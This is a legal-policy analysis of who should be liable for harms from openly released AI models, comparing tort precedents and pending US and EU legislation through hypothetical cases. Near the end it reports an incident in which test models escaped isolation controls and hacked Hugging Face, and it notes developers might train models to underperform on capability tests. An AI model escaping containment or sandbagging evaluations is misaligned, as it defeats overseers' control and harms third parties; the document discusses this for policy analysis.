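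Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical technologies before and after this change. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the others. Patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not fall significantly, probably because implants were a tiny part of the polymer market. Implant makers suffered most because they depended on materials they could no longer easily buy. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protected many material suppliers from such claims.

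Like these suppliers, open releasers earn little or nothing from each use and can't control what others build. A university might stop publishing models after one expensive lawsuit, even if it won, and small companies that relied on those models would have to find alternatives. But a drop in patents doesn't show how many of the missing inventions would have been safe or useful.

The supply of AI models is also harder to cut off. Implant makers lost their materials when DuPont stopped selling them, but Medley could keep using any model it had already downloaded, or switch to a new model from a Chinese laboratory that doesn't expect to pay American judgments. If liability drove away only the releasers that courts can reach, Medley would still have plenty of models but no solvent releaser to share the cost of Dana's claim.

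## Should giving a model away reduce the releaser's liability?

Besides liability's effect on investment, Tarn may raise a simpler objection, that it gave the model away. Many programmers would sympathise. In *Software Liabilities and Free Software* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier told them not to fear software liability proposals, because people who give software away have no business relationship with its users. He suggested that a "Good Samaritan-like law" could protect these programmers if courts did not recognise this.

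Most scholars have concluded that open-source developers should be exempt from software liability. Choi cites a 2024 review of writing on software liability that found no article in favour of including them. Meyers and Gibert (2024) are among the few who disagree. In *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software*, they argue that a complete exemption would harm security because open-source code makes up more than 80% of most modern applications.

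Schneier was writing about liability under a contract. His point somewhat weakens Felix's claim but not Ruth's, because she would have no contract with Tarn even if it had charged every user. To reduce her claim, Tarn needs a different argument, such as that the law should be lenient with people who do good.

### Charities, food and blood

American courts once accepted that argument. In *McDonald v. Massachusetts General Hospital* (1876), a patient complained that a student had set his broken thigh badly. The court held that a charitable hospital was not liable for its staff's negligence if it had chosen the staff carefully, partly because its money was meant for charity. By 1938, about forty states had adopted some form of charitable immunity, according to Choi.

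In the 1940s courts began to abandon charitable immunity, the rule that protected charities from negligence claims. *Georgetown College v. Hughes* (1942) concerned a nurse who was hurt when a student pushed a hospital door into her. Judge Wiley Rutledge thought it strange that a charitable person had to pay for carelessness when a charitable institution did not. Charities could also buy liability insurance by then, so a claim was less likely to ruin them. Most states have since abolished the immunity or cut it back. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi argues that special treatment for open models revives this discredited theory, and that a model's public benefits do not remove the reasons for requiring care.

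The old immunity would have done little to protect the releasers in this case. It covered institutions, so Joost could not have used it. Many courts also applied it only to claims by people the charity had helped. New Jersey still has a similar statute, which lets strangers to the charity sue. Ruth could therefore bring her claim there even if Tarn were a charity.

But donors may still deserve some protection even though complete immunity has ended, and American legislators have given some to people who donate food. They had to legislate because the common law did not reduce a food company's liability when it gave food away. Under section 406 of the second *Restatement of Torts*, a manufacturer that gives away its goods in the course of business is liable as if it had sold them. Other givers are liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the thing is dangerous, a rule that would give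 Joost little protection.

California passed the first law to protect food donors in 1977, and about ten years later every state had one. Some of these laws removed only strict liability, while others also protected careless donors. Congress worried that the differences discouraged national companies from donating, and members heard that Walmart would not donate for fear of lawsuits. In 1996 it passed the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act. The Act protects those who donate "apparently wholesome" food in good faith, usually through a non-profit organisation, unless their gross negligence or intentional misconduct injures someone who receives it. Congress defined gross negligence as conscious conduct by a person who knows it is likely to harm somebody's health. The Act therefore protects a supermarket that overlooks one spoiled tray, but not one that donates chicken it knows has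 been warm all weekend.

If Congress copied this Act for open models, Felix would lose a case in which Tarn had only tested its model badly. Felix would probably win if Tarn had published the model despite tests showing that it recommended toxic mixtures. Tarn would be safest if it ran no tests, because it wouldn't know about the danger. A statute for AI would therefore have to count a deliberate failure to look for obvious dangers as gross negligence too.

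The comparison needs care for other reasons too. Under the Act, food is "apparently wholesome" only if it meets legal standards for quality and labelling, and few such standards exist for AI models. Surplus food would otherwise go to waste, whereas Tarn could have offered its model through an API. Bad food usually harms someone who accepted a free meal, but Ruth got nothing from Tarn.

It is also unclear how much the Act achieved. Choi cites a 2006 article that found no documented lawsuit against a food donor before or after 1996. This may mean that the protection takes very little from victims, or that donors never needed it.

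The other precedent is liability for infected blood. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), Illinois's supreme court compared infected blood to bad food and held that a hospital could be strictly liable for supplying it. The state legislature reversed that result with a "blood shield" law. Between 1965 and 1972, the number of states with such laws rose from three to 41. Patients needed transfusions, and no test could then guarantee that blood was free of hepatitis. The laws ruled out strict liability but generally left hospitals and blood banks liable for negligence.

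This is closer to Tarn's position, since nobody can yet make a model's safeguards permanent either. But one scholar whom Choi cites thinks the shield laws slowed the adoption of safer techniques. A cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma existed by the late 1960s, and the industry did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. The shield laws may not have been the main cause of the delay, but they gave the industry less reason to hurry by making lawsuits less of a threat.

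Choi thinks the right rule depends partly on whether society has too little of what is donated or too much of it in poor condition. Food donors get lenient treatment because shops destroy so much good food. With code, he sees too many careless contributions and too few skilled people to maintain them, so he thinks donated blood is a better comparison than donated food. He would hold code donors liable for either professional negligence or gross negligence, and says his analysis extends to open weights.

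Under a professional standard, a court asks whether the defendant followed the accepted practice of competent people in the field, and a jury cannot substitute its own idea of what was reasonable. That works if the accepted practice is good. The standard would currently be too lenient on AI releasers, because hardly any of them report testing a hostile version of their model before publication. A gross negligence standard at least sets a minimum that does not depend on what other releasers do.

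Choi would also create a narrow exemption for academic exchange. It would cover code that researchers share on sites that are clearly for research only, but not code that people can readily run elsewhere. A university that posts weights anyone can download and run with one command would probably fall outside the exemption.

### What the public gains from open models

One argument for protecting releasers from liability is that what they publish is valuable, even if they publish it for selfish reasons. Nobel and colleagues mention a study in which an open Llama model did about as well as a leading closed one at diagnosing difficult hospital cases. Open release also gives small companies an alternative to the largest suppliers.

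In comments to the US government, the digital-rights group CDT (2024) predicted a wide range of benefits from open models, by analogy with open-source software. The analogy holds well for competition but less well for safety. A programmer who finds a flaw in source code can often see the cause and fix it. Someone who finds that a model recommends a toxic mixture can report it, but cannot find the cause by reading the weights. Even open-source software gets less outside scrutiny than its admirers suppose. According to figures Choi cites, about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer.

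Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues at Stanford made the best-known argument about liability in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a version of which appeared in *Science* the following year. They warned that liability for downstream harm was likely to "disproportionately damage" open developers. An open developer cannot monitor or ban its users, so under the same rule it is liable for more misuse than a closed developer and has fewer ways to prevent it.

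That is true, but it does not show that the burden is unfair. If publishing the weights causes twice as much harm as offering an API, one would expect the publisher to face more claims. The objection is much stronger where publication was worth the risk and the releaser took every sensible precaution, but in that case the releaser would owe damages only under strict liability. The Stanford group was also writing when open models could do far less. Its warning about lost innovation still applies, but the harm to be weighed against that loss has grown.

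A court that applies Hand's formula to the decision to publish a model already counts the model's benefits to the public. Lowering the standard of care because open models are useful would count those benefits twice, which is the main problem with using the innovation argument to justify special protection.

The best argument for reducing the releaser's liability is that juries make mistakes. The Volokh Conspiracy raises the concern that jurors will wrongly think a safer design was feasible. Suppose a careful release is worth $1 million to Tarn, a developer, and there is a 3% chance that a jury will wrongly order it to pay $50 million. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so Tarn keeps the weights to itself, however much the public would have gained. A gross negligence standard reduces this risk because a jury is less likely to mistake careful conduct for an extreme departure from reasonable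 care. However, it also frees Tarn from liability for ordinary carelessness.

Volunteers also complain that they cannot afford to defend even a case they would win. The Linux developer James Bottomley explains on Hansen Partnership's blog that open-source licences disclaim warranties because an open-ended duty to fix users' problems "wouldn't be sustainable". He is surely right about that duty, but a duty to take reasonable care before publishing is much smaller and requires very little of someone like the volunteer with the Finnish adapter.

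The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), replying to Bottomley, pointed out that most companies are tiny and exist to limit their members' personal liability. Developers could form one, which would protect them from the company's debts. But in American law people generally remain liable for their own carelessness, so Joost could not escape Dana's claim by forming a company. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 would not help him either, because it protects people who volunteer for non-profit organisations or public bodies, and he was working for himself.

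Legal costs are a problem for victims too. Ruth, who has a brain injury, is hardly more able than a hobbyist to pay for years of litigation. Legislators could reduce the cost of defending against weak claims, without weakening strong ones, by letting courts dismiss weak claims earlier or by making the loser pay the winner's legal costs.

### Should responsibility follow control?

Many people who want to protect releasers think the company that deploys the model should pay for harms instead. *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, notes that regulating deployment "shifts the liability burden from the developer to the user". On this view, the deployer decides what the model is for, who can use it and what checks surround it. The institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) adds that whether a tool is open or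 closed will not be the main source of risk.

Experience with ordinary software gives this some support. Sharma (2023), one of Nobel's co-authors, argues that companies selling proprietary software rely on open-source code without taking basic precautions, which adds to the burden on its maintainers. In 2021 researchers found a severe flaw, Log4Shell, in a component that two unpaid volunteers had written and large security companies used. More than two years after a fix came out, attackers were still exploiting the flaw on machines whose owners had not installed it, and it would be odd to blame the volunteers for those attacks.

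Different people control different risks from a model. Suppose Tarn could spend $200,000 on training to stop its model from recommending toxic mixtures, and that 300 companies build on the model. If each company spent $5,000 on a filter instead, the total would be $1.5 million, and Felix, who uses none of their products, would still be in danger, so Tarn should deal with that risk. Medley knows that its subscribers often take several medicines at once, so it can add suitable warnings far more cheaply than Tarn can. Lawyers and economists call the person in the best position to prevent a loss the "cheapest cost avoider". Choi observes that with open-source components this is often the person who wrote them, because they know best how the code works and how it fails.

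If only deployers and users are liable, Dana has a claim against Medley, which is enough as long as Medley can pay. Felix is both deployer and user, so he bears his own loss. Ruth has a claim against the criminal, but nobody can find him. He ran the model himself, so there is no separate deployer for her to sue, and she gets nothing unless her hospital was careless.

Defenders of the rule might accept this outcome for the sake of having open models, or say that governments should compensate people like Ruth. But Tarn had complete control of the weights until it uploaded them, and it chose to give that control up. A zookeeper who opens a cage cannot defend himself by pointing out that he no longer controls the tiger. Tarn has to argue instead that releasing the weights was reasonable, which is the issue in a negligence claim.

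### Leaving it to contract

Dean Ball would give contracts a larger role. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, he imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each commercial customer of an AI agent, while other systems calculate the risk. A developer might promise a florist generous cover against losses and offer a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms and require developers to publish basic information about their models. Participating developers would get protection from tort claims. He does not intend the scheme to handle catastrophes.

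This scheme would appeal to businesses such as Medley, which would know in advance what Tarn would pay instead of waiting years for a court to decide. It is harder to apply to a free download, because Tarn collects no fee to fund its promises and doesn't know who is running its model. But Tarn could offer the same weights either free with a disclaimer or for a fee with a promise to cover certain claims. The paid option would make the free version's disclaimer look fairer, since one of the Californian court's objections in *Tunkl* was that patients could not pay extra to keep their rights.

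A reader replying beneath Ball's article points out that the hardest cases are those in which a careless developer and the person injured have no contract with each other. Ruth is again in that position. Ball does suggest that contracts could provide for bystanders, but Ruth has no part in negotiating them, and Tarn and its customers have little reason to agree to pay her unless the law would otherwise make them. As the reader observes, the terms anyone would accept depend on what tort law would give them if they refused. A shield against tort claims removes that bargaining power.

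### Treating components differently

Nobel and colleagues think open releasers should not be treated as one group when deciding who deserves protection, because publishing weights and publishing a safety report have almost opposite legal effects. In their view, the law is lenient with developers that upload dangerous weights, while those that publish their safety tests and system prompts give claimants a "paper trail".

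They want liability law instead to penalise the reckless distribution of high-risk components and create safe harbours for disclosures that help people find faults. They also want the law to recognise intermediate arrangements, such as letting auditors inspect a dataset that the developer does not publish. They present this as a research agenda and leave others to draft the rules.

American law already protects some safety records. Claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can prove the same facts in other ways. A 2005 statute keeps much of what hospitals report to patient-safety organisations out of court. Such a rule would often do little harm to Felix's case, since his expert can repeat the tests on Tarn's weights.

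Excluding Tarn's report from evidence would combine badly with a gross negligence standard, though. Felix would have to prove that Tarn knew of the danger, and the report might be his only proof, so Tarn would be close to immune. A narrower safe harbour could protect a developer that published a bad result only if it also acted on the result before release.

A component-based rule has the advantage of covering Joost's adapter, if he publishes his changes that way. The file is small, cheap to make and free, yet its whole purpose is to remove safeguards. The rule's weakness is that components become dangerous in combination. A model may be poor at hacking until someone else publishes software that lets it plan and run long attacks. Nobel and colleagues admit that some of these interactions are impossible to predict. A court would have to judge each publisher by what that publisher could reasonably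 have known about the other components.

They also warn that any expansion of liability could ruin small community projects, which lack the reserves and insurance of large companies. So even a rule based on components may need to exempt some releasers, and legislators would have to decide which ones.

### Where could the line go?

Four possible lines would treat the releasers in this case quite differently:

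| Who gets reduced liability | Tarn | Joost | A university laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial releasers | No | Yes | Usually |
| Small releasers | Only if it is small enough | Yes | Depends on how the law measures size |
| Releasers of less capable models | No | No | If its model is below the limit |
| Anyone who was not grossly negligent | Yes, unless it ignored a serious danger | Doubtful | Usually |

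**Commercial motive** is the most familiar place to draw the line, since product liability law in the United States and the EU already uses it. It seems fair to ask more of a company that expects to profit. But motive is weak evidence of how dangerous a release is. Criminals built WormGPT on GPT-J, which came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and Joost, who commits the most reckless act in the running example, is a hobbyist. A company could also set up a non-profit foundation to publish the weights while it sold hosting and support. Courts would have to look at who paid for the training and who gained from the release. That will be hard, because a company can gain from a release in several ways. For Meta's release of Llama, Nobel and colleagues list free work by outside developers, pressure on rivals that charge and easier recruitment of researchers, among other benefits.

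A releaser's size helps predict whether it could survive a lawsuit, but is a poor guide to how much harm its models could do. DeepSeek, a Chinese hedge fund's laboratory, produced models that rivalled those of much larger companies. A large company could publish through a small subsidiary to qualify as small, so the law should count the whole corporate group and its investors' commitments. It should also set a date for measuring size, as the EU's rule for small software companies does. Small releasers are the least able to compensate an injured person, so excusing them from buying insurance would make that person's position worse.

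A liability threshold based on capability would match the danger more closely. *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, from R Street, a think tank that generally prefers light regulation, recommends "risk-tiered liability shields". Such a scheme would protect most hobbyists and universities, because they work with models that add little to what criminals can do. Developers could game it by training a model to do badly on the official test, or by publishing one just below the threshold and leaving others to improve it. The test should therefore measure what a skilled attacker can get out of the model.

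Capability is also the wrong measure for Felix and Dana, because a weak model may be more likely than a strong one to recommend a poisonous mixture or get a drug interaction wrong. If the law shielded the releaser of every model that could not be used to attack a hospital, Felix and Dana would be worse off and Ruth would be no safer. The limit on liability would therefore have to apply only to claims about misuse.

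A rule based on **degree of fault** avoids sorting releasers into classes. Anyone who gives a model away would be liable only for gross negligence or worse. Tarn would not be liable if it had tested its model fairly well but missed something. Joost might be, since he removed the safeguards on purpose. However, the line between ordinary and gross negligence is vague, and a claimant's lawyer can allege gross negligence anyway, so a volunteer may still have to pay for a defence. A developer could also try to stay ignorant of its model's risks, as under the food donation law.

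Clearer rules about testing would help with both problems. The consumer group Public Knowledge (2024) has suggested a safe harbour for open models based on certification and testing, and Hyperdimensional describes one for developers that follow industry best practices. A volunteer with a certificate could end a weak case quickly, and developers would have to test their models to get one. But if large laboratories write the standard, they may make it too expensive for small ones to meet or too easy for themselves.

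Legislators could combine these lines, for example by protecting non-commercial releasers of less capable models unless they were grossly negligent. That would cover the person with the Finnish adapter and most universities, and leave Tarn under the ordinary rules.

They could also borrow a distinction from the old charity cases, based on who was hurt. Someone who chooses a free model might reasonably accept more risk than someone who made no choice, so the law could lower the standard of care towards Felix but not towards Ruth. Dana's case would be difficult because she benefited from Tarn's model in a sense, but she paid Medley for the app and did not know the model was free.

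## What have legislators enacted or proposed?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that used the scale of training as a rough measure of a model's capability. It covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, but later proposals have reused several of its ideas.

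### SB 1047 and altered copies

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), listed in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to assess what other people might do to the model, including fine-tuning it and removing its safeguards. To do so, a developer planning an open release would probably have had to make a harmful version of the model itself before release.

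Under the bill, anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model, and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, became the developer of a new model. A model with smaller changes was meant to count as a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care over what derivatives might do. If the bill had covered Tarn's model, Tarn would therefore have remained responsible for Joost's cheap alterations. However, the definition of a derivative was poorly drafted. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would exclude nearly every copy anyone makes. A court would probably have treated that as a mistake.

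Many open-source developers feared the requirement that a developer be able to shut down its model. In the final text, the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so Tarn would not have had to shut down the copy on Felix's computer.

The bill also limited arguments about marginal risk. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find in sources other than models the bill covered. Tarn could therefore have argued that the information was in textbooks, but not that it was available from five equally large models that were already free to download.

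SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived liability for breaking its rules, or that shifted this liability to users in return for access. Tarn's disclaimer and Meta's indemnity clause would have been void to that extent. But only California's attorney general could have sued over the safety rules, so Ruth would still have needed an ordinary negligence claim, and the bill did not change negligence law.

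### What the states have enacted

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It has been in force since January 2026. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report about it before release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 covers open releases because it defines deployment to include letting other people copy or modify a model.

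California's SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, restrict disclaimers, or give injured people a right to sue over a breach of the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in at Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027.

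Since January 2026, another Californian law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. The law covers Tarn, Joost and Medley, but they can still make arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which are the arguments Tarn would use. The law does not affect disclaimers.

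By contrast, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January, protects a company from the state's penalties when somebody else uses its system for a purpose the Act prohibits. That protection does not extend to a negligence claim like Ruth's.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would affect both releasers and their disclaimers far more. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would let people sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about an AI system. Developers would also be strictly liable for systems that are defective and unreasonably dangerous.

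The bill has no exemption for open-source or free software. It applies to "sale or distribution", and its definition of a developer includes someone who makes a system for personal use. Commercial motive, which currently determines whether product liability covers a free release, would no longer matter, so a university or a hobbyist would have the same duties as Google.

Several provisions would help Felix. "Design" includes the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so Tarn could not argue that nobody designed its model's harmful behavior. A jury could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Financial loss counts as harm, so the customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent could also claim.

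The bill would help Ruth less. It covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which describes the attack on her hospital, but she would still have to prove a defect. To claim careless design, she would have to show a reasonable alternative, unless the court found the existing design "manifestly unreasonable".

The rule on altered models gives releasers surprisingly little protection. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change qualifies only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Tarn's licence authorises every change, and Tarn knew that people would remove the refusals. Prohibiting this in the licence would not help, because Tarn would still have anticipated it. The same wording might let Joost escape liability as a modifier, though a court could hold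 him liable on another basis.

Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act forbids developers to include contract terms that waive any right or unreasonably limit liability, and makes such terms unenforceable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* confirms that this covers contracts with both consumers and deployers (those who use or operate a system). The word "unreasonably" might allow a free model's licence to exclude some business losses, but a clause excluding all liability, like the one in the MIT licence, seems unlikely to be enforceable.

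Publishing such a clause could itself be unlawful, because the bill lets the federal attorney general seek civil penalties for violations of section 201. The Apache licence's exception for liability required by law might keep its wording lawful, but the bill does not address standard open-source licences, which developers have attached to millions of projects.

The Act would apply to every case filed after it became law, even if the release and the injury came earlier. A releaser would become liable for files it uploaded years ago and cannot recall, while a company that runs a closed model could at least change it before more people were hurt.

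The senators' bill would also allow a deployer to be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Airbnb could therefore be liable for defects in an Alibaba model as if it had trained the model itself. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before deploying there. This requirement would matter much less to a laboratory that has no American business and posts its weights online than to Alibaba.

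PolicyRisk's legislation tracker lists the AI LEAD Act as introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Federal law could also take claims away

The Trump administration wants national rules to replace many state AI laws. In recommendations to Congress in March 2026, the White House proposed barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Ruth's case fits that description almost exactly. Tarn would be immune from her claim, however careless it had been, if "penalise" includes awards of damages, but she could still sue if it covers only fines.

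In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposing parties, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would temporarily override some state laws, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework the same week. Khan (2026) analyses the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Congress had not enacted a general override of state laws by December 2026.

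An override can block lawsuits without mentioning them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during a heart procedure. A federal statute prevented states from adding their own "requirements" for approved medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that this barred the patient's negligence and strict liability claims as well as conflicting state regulations. Similar wording in an AI statute could defeat Felix's and Dana's claims too, and Tarn would then no longer need its disclaimer.

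### The EU's lighter rules for open models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers and leaves compensation and disclaimers to other laws. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes a graded approach that bans a few practices and sets heavier duties for riskier systems. General-purpose models, such as Tarn's, have separate rules.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights, with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A licence like Kimi K3's would probably not qualify for the exemption.

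A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, protect the model's security and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open releases, and their developers have to do most of the work before uploading the model.

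The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to an interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. From December, the Act also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Open-source systems are not exempt.

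The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, start in December 2027, but duties to report exploited flaws and serious incidents began in September 2026. The Act does not cover anyone who supplies free software outside a business. It creates a category between these volunteers and manufacturers, called open-source software stewards. Stewards are organisations, such as software foundations, that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. They must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and meet limited reporting duties, but regulators cannot fine them.

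A non-profit group that maintains a popular open model might want to be a steward. It is uncertain whether the Act covers weights, because it defines software as something that "consists of computer code". A safety filter supplied as a working program fits that definition more easily. If Tarn's release is commercial and weights are covered, Tarn is a manufacturer with the full set of duties. Medley would have to check the free components it uses, whoever made them.

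The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that criminals can break into. It would help Ruth against a company that sold her hospital insecure software, but it does not make Tarn responsible for a model that is good at breaking in. Like the AI Act, it does not restrict disclaimers.

### Using a broken rule in a claim for damages

None of these duties directly entitles a victim to compensation, but a breach can help the victim win a lawsuit. Under the EU's product liability directive, a breach creates a presumption that the product was defective if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. American courts commonly treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, with a similar limit.

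That limit can defeat a claim. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English shipowner ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and waves washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claimant could not rely on the breach because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading.

Tarn's failure to publish a summary of its training data would not help Felix, since that rule is mainly for copyright owners. Ruth could have a stronger argument based on a failure to test for hacking under Article 55. Tarn would reply that the article concerns large-scale harm, and that it regulates a developer's conduct rather than the safety of a product. No court has decided either point. In California, Ruth could argue that Tarn broke its own published plan under SB 53, but she would have to show that following the plan would have prevented the attack.

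An exemption from regulation also weakens private claims, because an exempt releaser has fewer rules to break. The AI LEAD Act would strengthen this link between regulation and liability by treating a product that broke a safety statute as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. Compliance would count in the developer's favour but would not be a complete defence.

### The debate after the Hugging Face break-in

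An incident during internal testing at OpenAI, rather than an open release, revived the liability debate in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. As OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites.

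At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in. Liu (2026) describes the hearing in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI had made the models, was running them and could stop them, whereas in Tarn's case an unknown criminal had an altered copy.

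Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability would probably require a statute. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

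Neither Hawley's slogan nor Ohm's suggestion specifies who would pay when someone other than the developer runs the agent. If the rule covers only the operator, it applies to OpenAI's tests but not to Tarn. If it also covers the developer, Tarn would have to pay for attacks by any agent built on its weights. Axios raises the further complication of a business that builds an agent on an open model and runs it on another company's servers.

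A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, these companies would need the technical means to cut off users and shut a model down completely. Companies that ignored an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. A company cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded, so unless the duty covers only copies the company controls, as it did in SB 1047, the largest companies could not lawfully publish the weights of covered systems. The bill remained a proposal in December, and its penalties would not by themselves compensate anyone or invalidate a liability disclaimer.

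The European Parliament split over AI liability rules on 22 October, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, wanted the Commission to bring back its withdrawn AI liability directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, called for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a similar position a week earlier.

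Van Sparrentak has identified a real gap, because the product liability directive compensates only individuals, and only for harm from products on the market. Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI was running tests. But an act that only filled that gap would not help people injured by weights that someone has already published. Restoring the old directive would help Ruth more, because it would make a negligence claim easier to prove. Neither proposal had become formal legislation by December.

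Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework. Stanciuc, citing a Politico report, says it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. If liability depends on what a model can do, it would apply to Tarn from the day Tarn uploaded such a model.

OpenAI can still supervise its closed models, so the rule would burden it less than competitors that release open models. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI chief Sam Altman has also warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source models. AISI's tests support his warning, but OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to ask whether any eventual bill would make the company liable for its own agents on the same terms.

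### Safe harbours and thresholds

Illinois's SB 3444 would protect an AI developer from liability for the worst disasters if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. It was still a bill when OpenAI supported it in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

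Oddly, under this scheme Tarn would face an ordinary negligence claim if an attack on a hospital injured only Ruth, but could use the safe harbour if the attack seriously injured a hundred patients. A releaser could qualify by publishing honest reports about a model, even if its decision to release the model was careless.

The federal RISE Act is narrower. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025, and it has not become law. It would shield developers from claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI to serve clients, provided that the developer documents the system's known failures and was not reckless. The act would still let Dana sue, because Medley sold its app directly to her, but a patient whose doctor had relied on Tarn's model might have a claim only against the doctor.

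A threshold instead limits a law to certain models, certain harms or both:

| Measure | Which models? | Which harms? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ calculations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| SB 3444 | Frontier models | 100 people killed or seriously injured, $1 billion of damage, or weapons of mass destruction |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | More than 10²⁶ calculations, and able to cause a catastrophe | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
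| AI LEAD Act | Any AI system | Any injury, including financial loss |

Computing power is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less of it, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Thresholds of harm exclude Felix and Dana, however badly the developer behaved.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its model bill in July 2026 for legislators to adopt. It is the only one of these texts with a special rule for open weights. For five years, a releaser would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by its model or an altered version of it. Universities and companies that only build on the model would be exempt. The bill would override liability waivers and clauses that make others indemnify the developer.

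Ruth might qualify if a court counted her hospital as critical infrastructure. The bill also adds up harm over any twelve months, so several small attacks using the same model could reach the threshold. But the five years run from release, so Tarn could stop being liable under the bill while people were still using its weights.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

None of the enacted laws described here requires releasers to buy liability insurance. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance and making them strictly liable for death or injury, up to €2 million. The Commission did not adopt the proposal. Because operator status depended on control over the AI, the developer of a hosted model could have counted as an operator, but a developer that published the weights and provided no further service probably could not have.

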